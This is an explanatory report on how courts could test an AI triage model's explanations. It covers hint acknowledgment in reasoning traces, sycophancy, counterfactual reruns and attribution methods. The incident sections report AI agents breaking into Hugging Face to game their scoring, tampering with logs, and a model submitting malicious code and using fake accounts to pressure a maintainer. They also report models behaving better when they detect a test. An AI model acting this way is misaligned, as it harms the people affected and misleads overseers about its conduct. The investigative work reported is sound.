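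Overall, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method of scoring the same traces raised the overall rate to 82.6%. Chen and colleagues reported much lower rates in 2025, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The percentage therefore depends as much on the test as on the models, but no version of the test comes close to 100%.

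How often traces acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4% for a leaked answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion, and 35.5% for an answer the model had supposedly given before. If a hospital runs its model on the same patient every day and Monday's recommendation is in the record, it could sway Tuesday's without appearing in Tuesday's trace.

By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counted 10,506 similar cases. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the hint and the answer left it out, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. Developers train models to give users a tidy answer without the working, so the omission need not be concealment. The family should still ask for the original trace first,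 because it is likely to contain more than the explanation on the screen or anything the model produces at trial. Recent models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so even a complete trace may omit what mattered.

### Whether a model can observe itself

A model's later explanation of its decision would be more credible if the model could inspect its own workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by recording the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as "dust" or "poetry". Lindsey then added that activity to a model while asking it whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept only about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the successes were not lucky guesses.

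The wording of the question made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers seemed to refer to the injected concept. In a follow-up study, *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not the researchers had injected anything. Better prompts raised its accuracy to as much as 84%. If a lawyer gets a "no" from the triage model, the wording of the question may be the only reason.

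In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's processing before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's answer depended on its own earlier processing, as a faithful self-report should, which is encouraging in one way. But someone who controls the weights can also get a model to claim words it did not choose.

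Lindsey used models from 2025 and earlier, and the most capable ones did best, so newer models may well do better. But noticing a single planted concept within one conversation is much easier than explaining why age outweighed other facts in a decision from months ago.

### Leading questions

Cross-examiners rely on leading questions, which suggest the answer and often allow only a yes or a no. Language models handle such questions badly, though in different ways. Huang and Zhang gave their models 240 short moral stories and recorded whether each model judged the narrator's action wrong or acceptable. To measure the effect of one line of pushback, they then replayed each conversation with and without it, running about 760,000 replays across all their tasks.

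| Model | Added reversals when the user confidently states the opposite view | Added reversals when the user mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

GPT-5 mini keeps its answer when somebody questions it, but a lawyer would be wrong to trust its reply to a leading question like "You refused this patient because of age, didn't you?" The hospital's lawyer could suggest the opposite to the same model and might get agreement too.

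Models are most easily swayed on close decisions. A confident opposing opinion moved them about 40 points more on stories where their own repeated answers were divided than on stories where those answers were always the same. A recommendation that the triage model would reverse in 45 runs out of 100 counts as divided. Consistent verdicts were more stable but could still change. Claude Sonnet 5 judged a first-aid story "acceptable" in all 21 preliminary runs, then switched to "wrong" after one line of disagreement. Claude Opus 5 was not swayed even on the divided stories, but a model that sticks to its verdict may still give the wrong reasons for it.

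Yes-or-no questions also distort the answers. Under pressure, the models often shifted toward "no", regardless of which verdict "no" meant. If the family asked whether the refusal was wrong and the hospital asked whether it was acceptable, the model might answer "no" to both.

Challenging a model's answer can expose a real error if the model has something to recheck. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the calculation when challenged and usually ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones when confidently contradicted. In one replay, it announced a recalculation but showed no work and gave a new wrong value. A jury that heard only "I have recalculated" could not tell whether the model had reworked the problem.

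Other experiments suggest that challenges are mostly harmful. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers and that false counterclaims changed 15 to 34%. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made correct answers wrong without fixing wrong ones. Sonnet 4.6 did correct its errors, but it had a sum to rework, and a recommendation about intensive care includes nothing as definite to recheck.

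A model has better reason to change its answer when the questioner supplies new facts. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes models that yield to pushback alone from models that correct a wrong answer once they receive relevant evidence. If the family's lawyer adds a specialist's note that was missing from the record and the model now recommends intensive care, the change may be sound. It would also support an argument that the note should have been in the record. But the new recommendation would rest on new evidence, so it would not explain the old one.

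### When a self-report should count as evidence

The philosopher Kristina Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes a standard for when a machine's statement about itself is evidence for what it states. The standard starts with two conditions, that the word "I" refers to the system producing the statement and that the state described helps produce it. A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the second condition, because today's weather played no part in producing the words.

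Šekrst tested statements about consciousness using small models whose developers had published their training stages. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurred in a collection of 383 billion tokens of general text. It occurred 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues that developers later used to turn a model into an assistant. The finished assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 runs when asked plainly. When told to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. Šekrst concludes that both the denials and the claims are good evidence of how people trained the model, but not of what goes on inside it.

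Under the resulting standard, a self-report is admissible only if it meets three requirements:

- its content stays the same when the question is framed differently, even if the new framing assumes the opposite
- "I" refers to the same system under every framing
- training did not install that form of words as the default, or else the report demonstrably depends on an internal state that researchers have identified by other means

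The family's expert could check the first requirement in an afternoon by asking the triage model for its reasons three times, first in neutral terms, then in a way that assumes age played no part, and then in a way that assumes age was decisive. If the stated reasons change to match what the question assumes, the model's report fails the requirement.

The second is trickier for a past decision than for a claim about consciousness, because "I" could mean the model version, the service with the hospital's instructions, or the particular run that produced the recommendation. The family needs to know about that run, but a later answer may only be about the model version or the service.

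To meet the last requirement, researchers would probably have to find the model's internal representation of the patient's age, change it while leaving the record unchanged, and see whether the explanation stops citing age. Šekrst accepts Lindsey's injection experiments as a narrow example of this kind of test. Such a test requires access to the model's weights and a skilled research team, so few families could arrange one.

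The standard is sensible, but it fits the triage case imperfectly. It was based on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial system has, and on statements about consciousness, which nobody can check independently. An expert can check a claim that age mattered by changing the age and seeing whether the decision changes. A court could therefore let an expert use an untested self-report as a starting point without accepting it as true. The first requirement is also insufficient by itself, because a vendor could train its model to cite "overall clinical condition" however the question was worded. The answer would then be stable but would reveal nothing about how the model made the decision.

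Šekrst would exclude reports that fail rather than leave the audience to discount them, because first-person sentences persuade people more than they should. Rule 403 already lets US judges exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. A judge could reasonably use that rule to refuse live questioning of the model in front of a jury, but should not use it to keep out the explanation on the doctor's screen, which the jury needs to see because the doctor acted on it. If the family could use the model's words as the hospital's own admission, the hearsay rule would no longer exclude those words, but they would be no more accurate.

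### Human witnesses also invent reasons

The hospital could object that this standard is unfair, because people also make up reasons after the event. Šekrst cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found in 1977 that people confidently explain their own behavior even when their explanation cannot reflect the real cause. Courts routinely hear testimony of this kind. The doctor, for example, might sincerely testify that poor lung function decided the matter, when the real reasons were that a long shift was ending and the unit was nearly full.

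Šekrst replies that human self-reports in general demonstrably depend on inner states. For example, they vary with the strength of a stimulus and stop under anesthesia. That answer works well for pain but less well for the reasons behind a decision, which a court wants to know and which Nisbett and Wilson found people explain badly. The objection seems largely right here, and it is far from obvious that the doctor's account of their own motives would be more faithful than the model's.

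The oath and the threat of a perjury charge discourage lying, but a witness who is honestly mistaken about their own motives will repeat the mistake under oath. They do provide someone to hold responsible. The doctor who testifies is the person who made the decision, and can lose a license or a reputation over it. A new session with the triage model shares at best its weights with the session that made the decision, and it has nothing to lose.

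Memory is the most useful thing a human witness adds. The doctor may remember phoning a colleague, seeing an empty bed, or glancing at the recommendation for ten seconds. These details may not be in the patient's record, but the lawyer can check them against phone logs and other witnesses. The model has no memory of that day, so anything it adds to what the records show is a guess.

But an expert can restart the model from the same point, with no trace of earlier questions, vary the wording of a question, and compare 200 answers. This is impossible with a human witness such as the doctor, because nobody can erase the effect of a leading question once a lawyer has asked it.

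The expert can also test whether the model would have decided differently if the facts had been different. To find out whether it would have sent a 60-year-old with the same lungs to intensive care, the expert can change the age and run the model again. A court can't test a doctor's claim this way and can only decide whether to believe it. Asking the model to predict the result is a poor substitute for running it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical AI, points out that a model may be good at explaining its current answer and bad at identifying what change would alter it, or the other way round.

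### Using answers as leads

Bolla and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanations as hypotheses about its reasoning, and a lawyer can do the same. The family's expert would give the original version of the model the same patient record and instructions, ask neutral questions in fresh sessions, and save every answer. Suppose that 150 of 200 answers cite age, 90 cite lung function, and 12 mention a nurse's note that the patient "did not want machines". The family's lawyer had overlooked the note. The expert can then test whether it affected the recommendation by deleting that sentence from the record. The answers alone don't show that it did, or that age mattered most.

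If an explanation leaves out a reason, that is even weaker evidence that the reason played no part. In Young's main count, about 30% of the traces contained no acknowledgment of a hint that had changed the answer, and the share was far higher for the final answers. The hospital therefore can't rule out the influence of a bed shortage by pointing to an explanation that doesn't mention beds. If the original trace does mention beds, the family has good grounds to demand the bed count for that night and any instructions about it. Those documents could prove that a shortage influenced the decision without relying on the model's explanation.

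Self-reports can also help the family if the hospital relies on the printed explanation to show that the model weighed the case properly. The expert can show the jury other explanations the same model produced from the same record. If those explanations give different reasons for the same recommendation, the jury has cause to doubt the printed one, and the family doesn't have to prove that any of the others is true.

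## Testing the decision by rerunning it

The family's expert can test the triage model's decision by rerunning the model on the original record and on altered copies of it. These tests can reveal an unstable decision or a hidden influence, which is much of what a cross-examiner hopes to do by asking questions. All figures for the triage case are invented.

### Repeating the original decision

The expert first reruns the model on the original record. Because the answer can vary between runs, the expert does this 200 times, each in a fresh session. The model advises against intensive care in 170 runs, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80 to 90%.

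Before anyone relies on the 85%, the expert should check that the rebuilt setup behaves like the one the hospital used, by rerunning the cases of other patients in the hospital's logs from the same week. If the logs show 12 refusals among 40 patients and the rebuilt setup typically gives about 12, the setup is probably right. If it gives 25, somebody has probably supplied the wrong instructions or the wrong version of the system.

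The hospital can use this result to argue that the doctor saw the model's usual recommendation, while the family can argue that the same record led to the opposite advice in 30 of 200 runs and that nothing on the doctor's screen showed this. If the model had advised against intensive care in only 10% of replays, the family would have a stronger complaint, that the hospital acted on an output the model rarely produces.

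A replay can't show that the recommendation was right. A model that has learned something false about old patients will repeat the error in run after run, so the 170 refusals are not independent opinions. The expert also can't count on recreating the original text word for word. That requires the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, and the vendor may not have logged it. Even with the seed, rounding differences can change the answer.

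### Changing one fact

Next comes a counterfactual test, a replay with one fact changed. The expert changes the patient's age from 81 to 61, leaves the lungs as they were, and runs the model another 200 times. It now advises against intensive care in 40 runs, or 20%, which is 65 points lower. The 95% interval for the difference is

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.20 × 0.80/200) = 0.65 ± 0.074,

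or about 58 to 72 points. Chance variation between runs can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

A civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not about a single event, and the family wants to know whether this patient's refusal depended on age. Out of every 100 runs, 85 end in refusal at age 81 and 20 at age 61. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) works out how far such rates can answer a question about one case. At most 20 of the 85 refusals would also have happened at age 61, so at least 65 of the 85, or 76%, depended on age. The upper limit is 80 of 85, or 94%, because only 80 runs in 100 favor intensive care at age 61. On these figures, age more likely than not made the difference to the recommendation.

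The same calculation gives weaker support to an argument about the lungs. The model would refuse an 81-year-old with healthy lungs in 45% of runs, so between 47% (40/85) and 65% (55/85) of the refusals depended on lung function. The range exists mainly because nobody can observe the same run with both healthy and unhealthy lungs, so more runs would not narrow it much.

The expert's edit needs as much scrutiny as the arithmetic, because the number 81 may not be the only trace of age in the record. Doctors often score pneumonia with CURB-65, which adds a point for patients aged 65 or over, and laboratories use age to estimate kidney function from a blood test. If the expert changes only the stated age, these figures will still reflect an age of 81, and the test may understate the influence of age. If the expert also recalculates both figures, the test will include the effect age has through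 them. Both tests are legitimate, but they measure different things, and the hospital's lawyer should ask which one the expert ran.

A careless edit can also create a patient who couldn't exist, such as a 61-year-old with a 58-year-old daughter. The model learned from real text, and its response to an impossible record may be a poor guide to how it responds to real patients. Edits that shouldn't matter, such as changing the bed number or rewording a sentence, are useful controls. If rewording a sentence moved the refusal rate by 30 points, a 65-point change from editing the age would be less convincing evidence that age mattered.

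In the same way, the expert can test leads from the model's own explanations, such as the nurse's note about machines. Suppose the expert deletes the note and the refusal rate falls from 85 to 83%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a 5-point rise to a 9-point fall, so the note may have had a small effect or none. Deleting a line about bed shortages from the hospital's standing instructions might give a very different result.

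An expert who tries enough edits will eventually find one that seems to matter. Out of 60 edits with no real effect, about three would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. The court should see every test the expert ran, including those that showed no effect. Better still, the two sides could agree on a list of edits before anyone runs the model.

### Dividing the result between facts

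When facts jointly affect the result, changing one at a time doesn't show how much of the result to attribute to each. The table gives the share of runs in which the triage model advises against intensive care.

| Patient's age | Healthy lungs | Poor lung function |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 5% | 20% |
| 75 | 30% | 70% |
| 81 | 45% | 85% |

The refusal rate for the actual patient is 80 points higher than for a 61-year-old with healthy lungs. Changing only the patient's age to 61 lowers the rate by 65 points, and removing only the lung condition lowers it by 40. These reductions add up to 105 points, more than the 80-point difference, because each includes the extra effect of having both risk factors.

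Software for feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output, often solves this with Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2017) adapted them for AI models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and their method, SHAP, became one of the most widely used. The share of fact *i* is

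*φ*(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every group *S* of facts other than *i*, including the empty group. *v*(*S*) is the refusal rate when the patient has the facts in *S* and baseline values for the rest. The result equals the average rise in the refusal rate when *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the facts one by one.

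With two facts there are only two orders. If age comes first, it raises the rate from 5 to 45%, a rise of 40 points. If it comes after poor lung function, it raises the rate from 20 to 85%, a rise of 65. Its share is the average:

- age: ½ × (45 − 5) + ½ × (85 − 20) = 52.5 points
- lung function: ½ × (20 − 5) + ½ × (85 − 45) = 27.5 points

The shares add up to 80, as they should. With 200 runs for each of the four rates, each share is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

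Shapley proved that only this formula meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that facts with identical effects get identical shares. An expert might therefore tell the jury that this is the only fair division, which is true in a narrow sense. But the proof assumes that somebody has already chosen what to compare the patient with.

The hospital could object that a 61-year-old is an odd comparison, because a typical patient on its pneumonia ward is 75. If the baseline is a 75-year-old with healthy lungs, the rates are 30% with neither risk factor, 45% with age alone, 70% with lung function alone and 85% with both. Age now gets ½ × 15 + ½ × 15 = 15 points, and lung function gets 40. Although the model behaved identically in both analyses, the family's expert can correctly testify that age mattered almost twice as much as the lungs, using the 61-year-old,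 and the hospital's expert can correctly testify that the lungs mattered more than twice as much as age, using the 75-year-old.

The baseline should depend on what the parties are arguing about. If the family says that the hospital turns away the old in favor of the middle-aged, a baseline of 61 is sensible. If the dispute is over why this patient fared worse than others on the ward, 75 is better. A jury that hears only "age: 52.5" can't tell that someone chose a baseline.

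Real records also contain many more than two facts. Twenty facts form 2^20 combinations, a little over a million, so testing each one 200 times would take about 210 million runs. Attribution software therefore tests a sample of the combinations or takes mathematical shortcuts. The expert also has to decide what counts as a fact, which is awkward when the system is a language model that reads a doctor's free-flowing notes.

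### When explanation methods disagree

Other attribution methods measure slightly different things. LIME makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs. Gradient methods calculate how much a tiny change in each part of the input would change the output, which requires access to the model's weights.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six such methods on the same predictions, using data that included criminal records, loan applications, news text and photographs. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, how to rank them, and even whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. Many data scientists told the researchers that they resolved such conflicts by habit or personal preference. A party to a lawsuit has a reason to hire the expert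 whose method favors its case.

Methods disagree partly because they address different questions, so their disagreement doesn't prove that every method is wrong. But some methods fail a more basic check. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested tools that highlight the parts of a photograph an image model supposedly relied on. They replaced the model's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some tools still produced nearly the same highlights. Those highlights traced the shapes in the photograph and revealed little about the model, yet they would look like a good explanation to a juror.

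A vendor could also cheat by building a system that behaves differently when it is tested, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues, demonstrated this with a model that classified real people by race. LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by feeding it altered records, many of which look unnatural. The model recognized such records and classified them by a harmless feature instead, so the explanations often pointed to that feature. Careful counterfactual tests are harder to detect because the altered patients are realistic, and comparing the replays with the hospital's logs is a further check.

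For most trials, a simple counterfactual test seems a better starting point than an attribution score. A jury can understand "we changed the age and refusals fell from 85% to 20%", and the other side can repeat the test.

### Influence and justification

Even if both experts agree that age had a large influence, the hospital can argue that age should matter because older patients are less likely to survive intensive care. Whether that is a good medical reason depends on how such patients fare, which rerunning the decision can't establish.

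A pneumonia study shows that a factor can really influence a model's prediction in a medically wrong way. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was in the data because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A model that acted on the pattern would have sent such patients home. An attribution method could have reported asthma's influence perfectly, but a doctor would still have had to notice the danger. The researchers noticed it because the model's rules were readable. They decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody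 could see.

The reason age affected the decision can also matter legally. The 65-point effect might come from an estimate of survival, or from a line in the hospital's instructions telling the model to favor patients under 70 when beds are short. The expert can measure how much the line contributed by deleting it and repeating both sets of runs. If the gap between ages 61 and 81 shrinks from 65 points to 10, most of the gap came from the instruction, and the family can ask who wrote that instruction. The judge would then decide whether it was unlawful.

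A finding that the stated age had no effect can also mislead, because the model might still be using a nursing home address or a pension number as a sign of age. Nor can any of these tests show whether the model's output affected the doctor's decision, since the doctor might have refused intensive care whatever the screen showed.

### Looking inside the model

Rerunning the model shows what changes its answer but not how. Interpretability researchers try to find out how by studying the numbers a model calculates while producing its answer. With access to the weights, they look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, such as old age, and then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the answer changes.

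In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced parts of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a pregnant woman with pain, headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should check for. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but the researchers found internal activity corresponding to it. When they suppressed this activity, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fitted a bile duct problem.

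That is much better evidence than a self-report, because a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. In the same study, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough total along one path while working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one.

If researchers could do the same for the triage model, they might find that the record activated a pattern for "dying patient" before the model had processed the lung results. The family would then have something close to the account of internal reasoning that a cross-examiner tries to get from a doctor. But the tools of 2025 were far too unreliable for this. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only part of the calculation. Analyzing a prompt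 of a few dozen words took hours of human work, and a hospital record runs to thousands of words.

The labels given to patterns can also mislead. Researchers, or other AI models, label a pattern "old age" by looking at the texts that activate it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues applied a common tool for finding such patterns to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. By the usual automated measures, the patterns it found were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A plausible label therefore proves little until someone has changed the pattern and seen the answer change too.

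Tools have no doubt improved since, and a judge should look at how the particular method was tested. For now, interpretability seems most useful as added support when it agrees with a counterfactual test. If the two conflict, the model's behavior is the safer guide to what it would have recommended.

### Reading the record of the Hugging Face incident

Two investigations from 2026 show how these methods work on real incidents, neither of which involved a death. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of the three researchers came from another research group, Redwood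 Research.

The investigators couldn't replay the agents' decisions because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They had to rely on about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

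The record showed that about 1,200 agents had been communicating when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Judging by their reasoning traces, they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could trick it, and they recognized the attack was outside their assignment.

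METR also found that AI agents had tampered with logs. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made the log show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The triage model produces only text and can't edit the hospital's logs. But if a hospital gives an AI agent broader access to its computers, a court should ask for a second record that the agent couldn't reach.

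Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators admitted they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. A lawyer who uses AI to search a vendor's logs should expect questions about all of these problems.

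### Replaying an incident with the facts changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test that July in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, about 21%, an investigator who repeated the test ten times would have roughly a 10% chance of seeing no such actions. A few clean reruns are therefore weak evidence that a system doesn't behave as alleged.

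To find out why the model had acted as it did, AISI's researchers built simulated copies of the test and reran them with facts changed (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI, 2026). In some reruns, they told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often concluded on invalid grounds that the people were part of a simulation. Other companies' models gave similar results.

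The reruns make it much less convincing to argue that the model attacked because it thought everyone involved was simulated, a defense that the original transcript alone might have supported. If that belief had been the real cause, telling the model that the people were real should have reduced the attacks. The reruns don't rule the defense out, because an edit controls only what the model reads, and the model may have treated the new information as part of the simulation too. Asking the model direct questions without rerunning the decision would have given a misleadingly good impression of it.

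Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's reruns, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a replay can make it look safer than it was. This should matter less for the triage model, because an exact replay gives it the same text it received on the day, with no new sign of a test. Counterfactual edits are riskier because an edited record may look artificial, and the expert should search the reasoning traces for remarks that it does.

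AISI had to simulate the test because an agent's surroundings respond to what it does. A driverless car poses the same difficulty. Engineers can run its software on the camera footage recorded up to the moment of the crash, but if they change the software and it brakes earlier, the rest of the footage no longer fits, and they have to simulate what the other drivers would have done. The triage model is unusually easy to rerun because it made one recommendation from one input.

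### What the investigators had that a family would not

OpenAI gave METR's team six days on its premises, conversations with nine of its researchers, and transcripts that it said were unredacted. It also switched off safety filters that had interfered with the analysis, raised the limits on how fast the team could use its models, and supplied free computing credits, of which the team used about $400,000. When the team found gaps in the first set of transcripts, OpenAI invited it back and gave it more transcripts. For a separate inquiry into incidents at Anthropic, METR agreed on eight weeks of access to transcripts and to staff who were free to share confidential information.

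AISI was in an even better position to replay its incident because it had designed the original test and run it on its own systems. It already had the instructions and the logs, and it could run the model involved. The triage family won't have the instructions, the logs or access to the model until the hospital and the vendor produce them. Their expert would probably meet the vendor's engineers only in a deposition, with the vendor's lawyers present.

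A lawsuit has some advantages over a voluntary investigation. In METR's voluntary investigation, OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the seven questions the team could study, and could remove non-public information from the published report. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to answer questions it would rather avoid, and its engineers have to answer under oath.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs more access than its team got at OpenAI. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier signs of it. For the triage case, being able to run the models would be enough for most of the tests described here. Running ten versions of the record 200 times each, at 10,000 tokens per run and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, would cost about $100, far less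 than the expert's fee.

The family's main difficulty is getting permission to run the version that made the decision while it can still be run. OpenAI said that the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unavailable even to its own researchers. If a vendor restricted the triage model in the same way after a death, the weights would still exist, but the family would need a court order before anyone could rerun the decision.

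## Due process for automated decisions in the United States

When a government hospital or agency relies on a model, the people affected can make a constitutional argument in addition to any based on evidence and discovery rules. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid federal and state governments to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. This usually means the government must give notice of its decision, reasons for it, and a fair chance to contest it. The requirement applies whether a clerk or a program made the decision.

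### Cross-examination in benefit hearings

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how New York City stopped welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified discussed it with the recipient and then with a supervisor, who sent the recipient a letter giving reasons for stopping payments. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped immediately, and the recipient could have a full hearing only afterward.

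The justices held that the city had to hold a hearing before ending someone's welfare, because people wrongly cut off could lose the means to live while they waited. They did not object to the letters, but they called it "fatal" that recipients could not speak to the deciding official or cross-examine the witnesses against them. The official also had to be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and give reasons. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the city did not have to provide one.

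The Court was thinking of human witnesses, who might have a faulty memory or bear a grudge. It also relied on the broader principle that the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. That principle is easier to apply to software than cross-examination is.

### The three factors

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits without first holding an evidentiary hearing. Eldridge received benefits for anxiety and back strain. After reading reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, a state agency wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. He disagreed in writing, but the benefits stopped. He argued that he should first have had a hearing like the one in *Goldberg*.

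The justices weighed three factors, which courts still use:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

Eldridge lost, in part because disability benefits don't depend on financial need and he would have received back pay if he had won later. The decision to end benefits also rested mainly on medical reports, which the justices considered more objective than the evidence in a typical welfare dispute, so a hearing would add less. Claimants already received the agency's reasons, could have a representative read the whole file, and could reply before payments stopped.

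### If the triage hospital were public

If the state ran the hospital in the triage case, the family would first have to show that the refusal took away something the Constitution protects. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally doesn't oblige a government to provide aid, even aid that someone needs to stay alive. The family would therefore want to point to an entitlement in state law, as the welfare recipients did. Assume a statute guarantees intensive care to every patient who meets published criteria.

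The private interest could hardly be greater, and no later hearing could restore it as back pay would have restored Eldridge's benefits.

The hospital would cite *Mathews* to argue that a hearing does little to reduce the risk of error in medical decisions. But the Court reached that conclusion about a process in which claimants could see their file and respond to it. The triage family learned nothing until it was too late. One possible safeguard is a second doctor who reviews each refusal without first seeing the model's recommendation. If the hospital refuses 1,000 patients a year, one refusal in ten is wrong, and the second doctor spends 20 minutes on each case and catches half of the errors, the reviews would correct 50 wrong refusals a year and take about 333 hours. *Mathews* provides no common unit for weighing its three factors, but the hospital would struggle to call that burden excessive.

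The hospital's strongest argument is that nobody can hold a hearing while a patient struggles to breathe and another may need the same bed. The patient would probably have recovered or died before a lawyer could cross-examine anyone. A court would probably accept a short explanation to the patient or a relative, a chance to correct the record, and a quick second opinion, with a fuller review afterward.

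### A secret score at sentencing

A prison sentence leaves more time for questions, but the defendant in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) did not get access to the formula behind the risk scores used at his sentencing. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The scores came from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of new crimes by comparing a defendant with a larger group, and Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

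Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treats the weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this kept him from verifying the information used to sentence him. The justices answered that he had seen the same report as the judge, could correct any errors in its 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and could argue that other facts made the scores wrong.

They did limit how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision. Any report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

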